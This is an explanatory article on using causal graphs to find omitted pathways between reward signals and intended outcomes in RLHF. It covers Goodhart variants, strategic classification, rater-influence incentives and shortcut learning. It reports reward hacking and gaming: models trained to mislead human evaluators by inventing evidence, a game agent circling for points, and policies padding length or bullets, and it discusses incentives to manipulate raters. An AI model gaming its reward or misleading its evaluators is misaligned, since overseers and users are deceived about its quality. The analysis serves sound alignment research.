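# Using causal discovery to find omitted pathways between reward signals and intended outcomes

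## Reward signals, intended outcomes and causal graphs

A reward signal is a number that scores an AI system's behavior during training, and the training procedure adjusts the system to increase that number. The signal stands in for an outcome the designers want but usually cannot measure at scale, such as users of a chat assistant getting their problems solved. Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that infers from data which variables influence which others. Researchers can use it on reward signals to look for influences that the designers left out of their own account of the system, such as raters' tendency to favor long answers.

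The intended outcome (V) is what the designers want the system to bring about. Approval (A) is the recorded judgment of a rater or user. The learned reward (R) is the score that a model trained to predict approval gives a response. Approval need not come from people. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, also lists feedback from other language models, fixed rules and tools such as compilers.

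### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

Raters usually compare responses instead of grading them. They see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to many such choices. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′:

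P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses and 75 choose y. The formula gives y a probability of 0.75 when its score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. Fitting finds that gap by minimizing the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With equal scores the loss is 0.69 per comparison. It falls to 0.56 at a gap of 1.10 and rises to 0.80 at a gap of 3, because the 25 choices for the other response then add much more to the loss. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

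The formula treats the 25 dissenters as noise around a shared taste. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), if the disagreement is real, then with unlimited data and a free choice of scores, the fit ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda count. So a reward model estimates what a pool of raters tends to approve, and its loss does not include V.

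The system that developers train on this reward is the policy, π, a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the policy at the start of this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Developers add this penalty for drift because a policy that chases the score alone can keep raising it while the quality of its answers declines.

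If the policy can take any form, the best one has a simple expression:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the starting policy produces the two responses above equally often, the trained policy produces y 75 percent of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.25, the odds become 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and the policy produces y about 99 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues, whose β is the inverse of this one, warn that optimization can in this way magnify errors that looked minor in the reward. The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the difference in reward, so if a bulleted list adds 1.10 points to the score, the policy moves toward bulleted lists.

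### The running example as a graph

Suppose a company has logged answers that two earlier models, an older and a newer one, gave to users' questions, with a thumbs up or down for each answer. (Single ratings keep the arithmetic short. In a comparison the same features matter, for two answers at once.)

| Variable | Meaning | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| S | source: the older or the newer model | none |
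| Q | quality: the answer is correct and complete, or not | S |
| F | formatting cue: the answer has a bulleted list, or not | S |
| L | length: long or short | none |
| A | approval: thumbs up or down | Q, L |
| R | learned reward: a score computed from the text | Q, L, F |
| V | intended outcome: the user's problem is solved, or not | Q |

In a causal graph, an arrow runs to each variable from each of its direct causes (here S → Q, S → F, Q → A and so on), and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Models* (2018) explains arrows in terms of intervention. X is a direct cause of Y if, with the other variables fixed at some set of values, changing X from outside changes Y. The graph has no arrow from A to R because the reward model computes its score from the text alone. Past ratings shaped the model's weights, but it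 scores a new answer before anyone has rated it.

A causal graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows. As Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics*, a missing arrow means that there is no influence, while an arrow only allows for one, of a strength still to be estimated. In this graph, the missing arrow from F to A is the assumption that raters do not care about bullets, and the missing arrow from L to V is the assumption that length does not solve anyone's problem.

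A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The same variable can have different roles on different paths. On S → Q → A, quality is a *mediator* because it transmits the source's effect on approval. On F ← S → Q → A, the source is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes bullets and approval correlated although neither causes the other. On Q → A ← L, approval is a *collider* because both arrows point into it.

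### Conditional independence

The following invented numbers illustrate the graph. Each model wrote half of the answers. The newer model gives good answers 80 percent of the time and the older one 20 percent. The newer model also uses bullets in 80 percent of its answers and the older one in 20 percent, but within each model, bullets and quality are independent. Half of all answers are long, and length is independent of model, quality and bullets. Raters approve 20 percent of poor short answers, 40 percent of poor long ones, 70 percent of good short ones and 90 percent of good long ones. Good answers solve the user's problem 90 percent of the time, and poor ones 10 percent.

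In the log, answers with bullets receive approval 64 percent of the time and answers without them 46 percent. This difference disappears among answers of the same quality. Good answers receive approval 80 percent of the time and poor answers 30 percent, with or without bullets. Approval and formatting are *conditionally independent* given quality, which means that once Q is known, learning F does not change the probability of A. Looking within one level of Q is called conditioning on Q, and here it blocks the path F ← S → Q → A.

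Conditioning on a collider has the opposite effect and can make independent variables dependent. In the full log, quality and length are independent, and half of the answers are good whether they are long or short. Among approved answers, 78 percent of the short ones are good but only 69 percent of the long ones, because the poor answers that were approved were often approved for their length. *Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017) gives an extreme example in which two unrelated variables, each 0 or 1, determine each other completely among cases where their sum is 1. A company that surveys only users who gave a thumbs up would find that short answers solved the problem 72 percent of the time and long ones 65 percent. It might conclude that length does harm, though length does no harm in this example.

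The general rule is called d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains some variable on the path that is not a collider, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. If the set blocks every path between X and Y, X and Y are independent given the set. Causal discovery algorithms work backward from independences in the data to the graphs that could have produced them.

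All of this assumes an exact measure of quality. A reward model can only estimate quality from the text, and an estimate does not fully block the path, so formatting keeps some predictive value and the fitted model gives it weight. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with length in place of F. A hidden variable drives both content quality and length, preference depends on quality alone, and the reward model gets a noisy measure of quality along with the exact length. The model learns a weight on length, so padding an answer raises its score with no change in content.

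### Observing a variable and setting it

Observing F = 1 means selecting the answers that already have bullets, whereas setting F = 1, written do(F = 1) in Pearl's notation, means putting bullets into every answer, whichever model wrote it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, describe setting a variable as surgery on the graph that removes every arrow into F and leaves everything else unchanged. Once S → F is removed, no open path connects F with A.

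If the log records S, nobody has to run the experiment to predict its result. Their adjustment formula takes the approval rate of bulleted answers within each source and weights the sources by their share of all answers:

P(A = 1 | do(F = 1)) = Σₛ P(A = 1 | F = 1, S = s) · P(S = s) = 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.55

For do(F = 0) the result is also 0.55. The observed 64 percent is an average of the same two rates, 0.70 and 0.40, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because the newer model wrote four fifths of the bulleted answers. The formula works only because the graph identifies S as the variable to adjust for, which a table of correlations would not have done.

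Here are the rates of approval and of solved problems as each feature goes from absent to present (for length, from short to long):

| Feature | A, observed | A, set | V, observed | V, set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality Q | 30% → 80% | 30% → 80% | 10% → 90% | 10% → 90% |
| Length L | 45% → 65% | 45% → 65% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| Formatting F | 46% → 64% | 55% → 55% | 36% → 64% | 50% → 50% |

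Length is associated with a 20-point gain in observed approval and formatting with an 18-point gain, but only length causes raters to approve more often. Observed outcomes are no more reliable, because bulleted answers solved far more problems than other answers, even though adding bullets would not solve any more problems.

The difference matters because developers fit a reward model to observed answers and then use it to train a policy that controls the features of its own answers. If the reward model gives weight to both length and bullets, a policy can earn a higher reward by making every answer long and bulleted without improving its quality. Approval then rises from 55 to 65 percent, entirely because of length, while the share of solved problems stays at 50 percent. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore treats the responses shown to a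 rater as a treatment and the rating as its outcome. It argues that a robust reward model has to predict the answers to "what if" questions, such as how preferences would change if someone made a response more concise. Answering these questions from observed ratings requires assumptions about how the data came about.

### Finding the links the designers left out

The designers in the example probably had a smaller graph in mind, in which quality raises approval, the reward predicts approval, and quality solves the user's problem. They left out L → A and F → R. The question is whether someone with the logs of responses and ratings, and perhaps of outcomes, could find such pathways. They may be correlated cues like F, rater biases like L, ways of raising the reward that never occur in the logs, or effects on V that the reward does not reflect. Any answer from logs alone is limited because,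 as Pearl points out, every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

One can ask why the reward is high or whether the things that make it high also produce V, and how far one can get depends on the question. Because the reward model is a program, anyone with access can investigate the first question by changing an answer, scoring it again and seeing how R changes. Learning why approval is high requires more, either new ratings of altered answers or assumptions about the existing ratings.

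Work on reward models often does not distinguish between the two. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for instance, divides the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factuality, that determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, that only correlate with preferences or with the question. In the running example, both L and F would count as spurious, but they need different fixes. A reward model that predicted approval perfectly would not use F, but it would still reward length, because the raters do.

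A developer cannot tell from the approval log whether length deserves a reward. Suppose the graph is wrong and long answers do help users, so there should be an arrow from L to V. If the company never recorded V, its log of responses, ratings and scores would look exactly the same. But the raters who favor long answers would be right, and training that preference out of the reward model would leave more users with their problems unsolved.

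## What an omitted pathway is

An omitted pathway is a link that designers left out of their account of how a policy's behavior, its reward and the intended outcome are connected. Omitted pathways fall into four kinds (correlated cues, rater biases, unexercised pathways and unscored effects), depending on whether a feature of an answer affects the raters' approval, whether it affects the outcome, and whether it varies in the data. This working division is not standard in the literature, and a single feature can fall under more than one kind.

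### Four kinds

A *correlated cue* is a feature that affects the learned reward but not approval. In the running example, the cue is bullets, and the arrow F → R appears only because the newer model writes both more bullets and better answers.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a probable real case. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score outputs with creature words higher than other outputs for the same problem. OpenAI reports no test of whether people found the goblin answers more playful, so the reward may partly have reflected a real preference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran such a test for jargon in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers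 to add jargon and showed both versions to people and to reward models. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs and scored the jargon version higher far more often than people chose it.

A *rater bias* is a feature that affects approval but does not serve the intended outcome. Length is one example, with L → A but no L → V. Agreement with the user is probably another, since *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that it is consistently one of the features that best predict which answer people prefer.

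In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness in the same experiment. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the answers, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points for the programs, while correctness barely improved. The question-answering models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, so persuasiveness corresponds to L in the graph.

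An *unexercised pathway* is a way of raising the reward that never occurs in the data. Suppose the reward model gives a very high score to any answer that ends by congratulating the user on a solved problem (G), but no logged answer ends that way. The arrow G → R exists, but G is 0 in every row, so no comparison within the log can provide evidence about it. Wen and colleagues list a well-known case from 2016, in which a boat trained to play a game earned its reward by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. This behavior would have been hard to predict from records of ordinary play.

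*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how training amplifies a rare response. A policy gives three responses to a prompt with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

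| Penalty weight β | Share of the rare response | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

Mild optimization helps, because it mostly moves the policy from the second response to the first. Stronger optimization does harm. If the rare response started at one in a million, a log of 100,000 answers would most likely not contain it, yet at β = 0.005 the best policy would produce it more than 99 percent of the time. (The formula describes an ideal optimum. A training procedure that learns from sampled responses might never draw this one.)

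An *unscored effect* is an effect of behavior on the intended outcome that the reward does not reflect. Suppose some answers fix the user's problem with a command that also turns off the computer's backups (E). The graph has E → V, because the user later loses files, but no arrow from E to A or R, because backups affect neither the rater's judgment nor the reward model's score. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes the general case, in which the reward depends only on the text and the user's benefit depends only on the actions that the text sets off. Two texts with the same reward can then lead to very different actions, and nothing in training favors the better one. The paper's theorem that systems will promise more than they do also assumes that training favors text that sounds helpful.

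An experiment by Wen and colleagues provides a real example of an omitted pathway. The training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise. Training made the programs less readable, and therefore harder to maintain, but the tests did not measure readability.

Each kind calls for different data:

| Kind | Graph | Data that could reveal it | Data that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
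| Correlated cue | F → R, no F → A | Scores and new ratings of the same answers with and without the feature, or a log that records the common cause S | Scores alone |
| Rater bias | L → A, no L → V | Ratings and outcomes for answers whose length someone has set | Ratings and scores alone |
| Unexercised pathway | G → R, but G never varies | New answers from a trained policy or a deliberate search, with their scores and outcomes | The existing log, however large |
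| Unscored effect | E → V, no E → A or E → R | Outcomes recorded together with the behavior, for long enough that the effect can appear | Ratings and scores alone |

### The variants of Goodhart's law

Much of the writing on rewards that go wrong starts from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a metric M can break its relationship to a goal G.

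In the *regressional* variant, the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. If goal and noise are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the average G at M = 4 is only 2, but it still rises with M. The damage depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the Goodhart effect weak if goal and metric stop correlating as optimization continues, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. According to results summarized in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful as long as extreme values are more common in the goal than in the noise. As extreme noise becomes more common, optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

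The *extremal* variant occurs when optimization moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, such as wind speeds beyond what a gauge can measure. In the *causal* variant, the intervention itself breaks the relationship, as when a teacher changes the grades so that they no longer measure learning. The *adversarial* variant involves another agent with its own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

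The unexercised pathway matches the extremal variant best. It also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, in which an agent finds a cause of the metric that was "unobserved or constant" in the structure the regulator first considered. Which variant applies depends on whether another agent is looking for the pathway.

Manheim and Garrabrant's variants describe what the optimizer does, whereas the four kinds of pathway describe what the designers' graph lacks. Answer length illustrates the difference. If a company only picks the highest-scoring answer from several logged ones, length is an extra cause of the metric, and the result is a worse regressional effect. If a policy writes longer answers to earn the reward, Manheim and Garrabrant would call it a causal effect if one sees the policy as the developer's tool, or a cobra effect if one sees it as an agent in its own right.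 The missing arrow is L → A in every case, and the same data would reveal it.

Omitted pathways do not match Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law in two cases. Raters' random slips cause regressional effects without any omitted pathway, and the remedy is to collect more ratings per answer rather than add an arrow to the causal graph. Unscored effects have no variant of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant consider causes of the goal that the metric does not reflect, but they treat them as added error. That is reasonable until training shifts one of these causes systematically, for example by favoring commands that switch off backups.

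In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi distinguish three causal structures, including the ordinary confounder, and conclude that ignoring the structure during learning leads to misalignment between goal and proxy. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts mistakes by whether the error is in the causal arrows, the shape of an effect or the distribution of the random part. Only an error in the arrows amounts to an omitted pathway. A designer who knows that length affects the outcome has that arrow right, but can still get the shape wrong by assuming that the tenth paragraph helps as much as the second.

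### Gaming and improvement

We still need to know whether the outcome improves when a policy responds to its reward. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) study this question for people who adapt to a decision rule. In their example, a company screens software engineers partly by their open-source contributions, and applicants respond by contributing more. The rule leads to improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but to gaming if skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more.

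Formally, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximizes

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the score and c is the cost of the change. The improvement that f brings about is

I(f) = average of Y after everyone has responded − average of Y before

where Y is the quality that the company cares about. A positive I(f) is improvement, and anything else is gaming. For a language model, one can read f as the reward, Y as V and the KL penalty as the cost. A policy that makes every answer in the running example long solves no more problems than before, so I = 0 and the policy is gaming the reward. A policy that makes every answer good raises solved problems from 50 to 90 percent, an improvement of 40 points.

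Whether a reward produces gaming depends on the costs of changing features as well as on the causal graph, so it isn't true that a reward is safe exactly when it uses only features that cause V. Miller and colleagues show this with a counterexample. In the chain X → Y → Z, let X be the research behind an answer, Y its quality and Z the number of sources it cites. The score depends only on Z, which has no effect on quality. The cost of changing X by a_X and Z by a_Z is ½(C₁₁a_X² + 2C₁₂a_Xa_Z + C₂₂a_Z²), with the constants scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The writer's best response changes X by −C₁₂ and Z by C₁₁, and quality changes by −C₁₂. If C₁₂ = 0, the writer adds citations without doing more research. If C₁₂ = −1, doing research lowers the cost of adding citations, and quality rises by 1 even though the score doesn't measure it. If C₁₂ = 1, quality falls by 1.

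Their main theorem says that anyone who could always design rules for improvement could also work out the directions of arrows in a causal graph. Such a person would have a solver that takes the joint distribution of some features and a label, along with the costs of changing the features, and either returns a rule that improves the label or reports that none exists. Suppose two variables, P and T, are known to be connected by an arrow of unknown direction. The solver is given T as the label, with changes to P free and all other changes too expensive to be worthwhile. If the arrow runs P → T, some change to P raises the average of T, and a rule can reward that change, so the solver must return a rule. If it runs T → P, changing P does nothing to T, so the solver must report failure. Repeating this procedure for each arrow gives all the directions.

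Observational data generally cannot determine the direction of every arrow, so a solver that always succeeds must have causal knowledge from another source. For example, someone deciding whether to reward bullet points has to know whether bulleted answers solve more problems because F causes V or because S causes both.

The argument assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This fails if, say, the cause only makes the effect more variable. Miller and colleagues also say that theirs are not hardness results, since nothing prevents designers from doing the causal work. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes designing good incentives as equivalent to identifying the causal model. The theorem is weaker than that because it uses a solver that works for any costs. A designer who gets one reward right, perhaps by luck as in the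 citation example, need not know the whole graph.

Knowing the graph may not be enough either. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites earlier work showing that no rule can bring about improvement in a single round if a unit of improvement takes more effort than a unit of gaming. Repeated rounds make this less of an obstacle because an improvement lasts and keeps bringing benefits. If improvement takes 3 units of effort, gaming takes 1, and benefits in future rounds offset 70 percent of the effort of improving, the net effort is 0.9, which is less than that of gaming, so improvement becomes possible. The corresponding worry for a language model is that its policy can learn to give convincing answers far more easily than correct ones.

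### Length, confidence and formatting

So far, length has been a pure bias, but sometimes users need a long answer. Suppose half of the questions ask for instructions and half for a single fact. A long answer raises the chance of solving the problem by 20 points on instructions and lowers it by 20 points on facts, while raters approve of long answers 20 points more often on both. The raters' preference for length, the arrow L → A, is therefore justified on instructions but a bias on facts. On average, length has no effect on V, just as in the running example. Compared with a policy that always answers briefly, one that lengthens every answer solves no more problems, while one that lengthens only its answers to instruction questions solves 10 points more overall. A reward that ignores length does not encourage the policy to make this improvement.

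Confidence is a harder case, because the policy can make it uninformative. Suppose a model sounds confident in half of its answers and is right in 90 percent of those, but in only 50 percent of the answers it hedges. Users trust the confident answers and check the hedged ones, which catches half of the errors. They end up with the right answer 90 percent of the time when the model sounds confident and 75 percent when it hedges, or 82.5 percent overall. Raters who approve of confidence are rewarding something that does indicate a correct answer. But if training on their approval makes the policy always sound confident, its answers are no more accurate than before, users stop checking, and they end up with the right answer only 70 percent of the time. Confidence indicated quality, but it also affected the outcome by determining which answers users checked. Something similar may have happened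 in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where evaluators more often labeled wrong outputs as correct with high confidence after the model was trained.

Formatting can be a mediator and a cue at the same time. Suppose bullets add 5 percentage points to the chance that a problem is solved, whatever the quality of the answer. Then F is a mediator on S → F → V and remains a cue on F ← S → Q → V. Bulleted answers in the log now solve 69 percent of problems and the others 36 percent, but the bullets themselves account for only 5 of those 33 points. A reward that ignores bullets misses this benefit, and one that credits them with the whole difference overstates their effect by 28 points. A correct reward requires an estimate of the effect along the mediating path alone, because neither "mediator" nor "cue" fully describes the feature.

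### The incentive to influence the rater

A policy can also change the person who does the judging. Causal influence diagrams represent this possibility. They are causal graphs with two special kinds of node: decisions, which an agent makes, and utilities, whose expected sum the agent maximizes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to define an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has one on a variable X if, for some alternative decision d and under every optimal policy,

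E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where everything apart from X and its effects still follows the agent's actual decision. In other words, it would matter to the agent's utility if its decision could affect X separately from everything else. They prove that a graph admits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. The arrows do not determine how strong the incentive is.

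Their example is a recommender system that maximizes clicks. The path posts → user's opinions → clicks means that the system may get more clicks by changing users' opinions. With human feedback, the path is answer → rater's belief about the answer → approval. This path exists whenever a person sees the behavior before judging it. Correct and misleading answers both raise approval along this path, and the criterion does not distinguish between them. It also does not show intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome, but the path alone is not enough.

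When a fixed reward model supplies the reward, it computes the score from the text, and no path in the diagram runs from the answer through a human rater to the score. By the graphical criterion, the policy therefore has no incentive to influence a rater. Yet in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, policies trained on a fixed reward still misled the people who later judged them. For question answering, the reward models had learned what persuaded earlier raters, and the same arguments persuaded new ones. Misleading the new raters was a side effect, and Everitt and colleagues note that their definition excludes side effects.

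*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the incentive. The designers identify a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's preferences, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action. In the paper's example, an agent can take a long route for a reward of 1 or a short route for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets the 10. Under the path-specific objective, the score assumes that the person is still standing there, so the short route earns nothing and the agent takes the long one.

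In the running example, an objective of this kind would give each answer the approval it would have received at a default length. If the default is short, approval starts at 45 percent, stays there if the policy pads its answers, and rises to 70 percent if the policy makes them all good. This works only if cutting the path through length loses nothing of value, and in the example with instructions and facts, it would remove the reward for helpful length. The rater's belief about the answer is even harder to treat as delicate, because quality also affects approval through that belief. Holding it fixed would remove the signal about quality along with the manipulation.

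Removing a system's incentive to influence users does not stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested, in a simulated recommender, an objective designed to remove this incentive. Users' preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if unintended influence is harmless, a property the researchers call stability and consider hard to prove. Experiments cannot in general identify path-specific effects that unfold over several time steps, though simulations can compute them.

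### Graphs drawn by hand

All of these methods start from a graph that someone drew, and researchers draw the same system differently. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* puts length, bullets and confident tone into one node, a "spurious mediator" that affects the reward model's estimate but not the true preference. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also treats length and style as factors that do not influence the true reward, and requires the score to be insensitive to them. If the true reward means the raters' approval, this groups cues that only correlate with approval together with the raters' own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found, for instance, that people share much of the reward models' preference for lists.

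*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead starts from the intention behind the prompt and a second hidden factor, which it assumes is independent of the prompt. It then strengthens the link from intention to reward. In such a graph, length that the question calls for could count as part of the intention. These graphs are assumptions, and the choice between them determines whether training should suppress or encourage a long set of instructions.

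Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires known causal relationships, but note that many of these follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective. That holds for the arrow from a text to its score, but much less for what happens inside a rater or a user. Farquhar and colleagues list graph discovery as an open problem because it is unclear which variables to use in real settings. Checking every path in a diagram against a graphical criterion can still miss a feature that has no node.

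Hardly anyone would have thought to include a node for goblins in a causal graph. OpenAI began investigating after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include the words in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the model's launch. OpenAI later found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so it compared rewards for outputs with and without the words. Even a graph with a node for goblins and gremlins would have been incomplete, because a search of GPT-5.5's training data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

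## How learned rewards come to rely on shortcuts

The reward behind the goblins may have relied on a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on test data resembling the training data but fail when conditions change. In its simplest example, a small neural network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it has learned positions instead of shapes. The first test could not have revealed this, since classifying by position and classifying by shape give the same answers on those images.

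A less artificial case is a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. The hospital corresponds to the source model S in the running example, and the token to bullets.

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what it is supposed to predict. If the target is rater approval, a rule that relies on a cue merely correlated with approval is a shortcut. A rule that reflects a rater bias need not be, because raters who like long answers will probably keep liking them. One case that Geirhos and colleagues list, a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions, looks more like a rater bias. The tool favored men, and removing applicants' names did not help because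 the tool could still infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

### Why training favors shortcuts

One reason is that once an easy cue separates chosen answers from rejected ones, training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything else. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the pressure to widen the gap between the scores of a chosen and a rejected answer is 1 − σ(gap). This is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 at a gap of 3. If bullets alone separate a pair by three points, that pair contributes only about a tenth of its original pressure toward learning anything about quality. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about cross-entropy losses, which include this one, and add that the usual training algorithms favor simple functions anyway. Which functions are simple depends on the network. For example, a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image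 in the same way, could not have used the positions of the stars and moons.

Limited data is a second reason. If bullets and quality point to the same answer in 98 of 100 comparisons, a dataset of 1,000 comparisons has only about 20 that could help the model tell them apart. A larger dataset has more of these comparisons, but in the same proportion. Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcuts rarely disappear just because a dataset grows.

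The third reason is the imperfect estimate of quality already seen in the running example, which leaves bullets some predictive value even with unlimited data. Among answers with the same estimate, the extra approval that bullets predict depends on how often the estimate is right:

| Estimate of quality is right | Extra approval predicted by bullets |
|---|---|
| Always | 0 points |
| 95% of the time | 4 points |
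| 80% of the time | 12 points |
| 50% of the time | 18 points |

A model that gives bullets this much weight is making the best possible predictions for the log.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers studied the causal side of this problem first in imitation learning, where a policy learns to predict an expert's actions, and later in learned rewards. The main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a driving policy that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for a while, the light predicts braking in the next moment too, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. The policy predicts the recorded driver's actions well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking and never a reason to start. An identical network that cannot see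 the dashboard drives well.

More information can make a policy worse without increasing its error on held-out recordings. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which giving the policy the car's recent path improved its predictions of the expert's actions, but the distance driven fell from 269 to 145 and collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5.

Their remedy has two phases. In the first, they train policies for all the candidate causal graphs at once. Each of n features may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ graphs. A graph is a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones, and a single network f learns the policy for every mask:

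π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each feature by its entry in the mask, which removes any feature whose entry is zero. The masks are random during training, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whichever features remain.

In the second phase, interventions determine which mask to keep. One version runs the policies. It draws a mask, lets the policy act for an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression of these totals on the masks gives each feature a weight, and later draws favor masks with high total weight. Suppose the only features are the pedestrian ahead and the brake light, and the episodes earn these (invented) totals:

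| Features the policy sees | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Brake light only | 10 |
| Pedestrian only | 90 |
| Both | 20 |

The pedestrian gets a weight of 55 − 5 = 50 and the light a weight of 15 − 45 = −30, so the procedure keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. With 30 features, the linear form requires estimating only 30 weights instead of evaluating about a billion masks.

The other version runs the mixture of policies to collect situations, selects those in which the policies disagree most, and queries the expert about what to do in each. It then looks for the mask whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

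De Haan and colleagues tested this on five control tasks, adding a record of the previous action to each. On the two simpler tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, the true causes were identified both by running policies and by querying the expert, and running policies took only tens of episodes. On three Atari games, where a separate network had to extract features by compressing the screen image, running policies again helped but expert queries did not. The researchers suspect that agreement with the expert is too imperfect a substitute for the game's own reward. The method also needs features that separate causes from other variables. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's features by a random rotation, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

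For a reward model, asking the expert corresponds to collecting new ratings of selected answers, which can show what causes approval. Running policies corresponds to measuring whether users' problems get solved. Running policies is the more successful approach, but developers usually cannot measure that outcome at scale. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) requires neither expert queries nor outcome measurements. Its method changes only the state in which an episode starts, then masks the observations that these changes show to be confusing. The paper demonstrates this on two small control tasks, CartPole and Reacher. The method may mask more observations than necessary, though further interventions reduce the excess.

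### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

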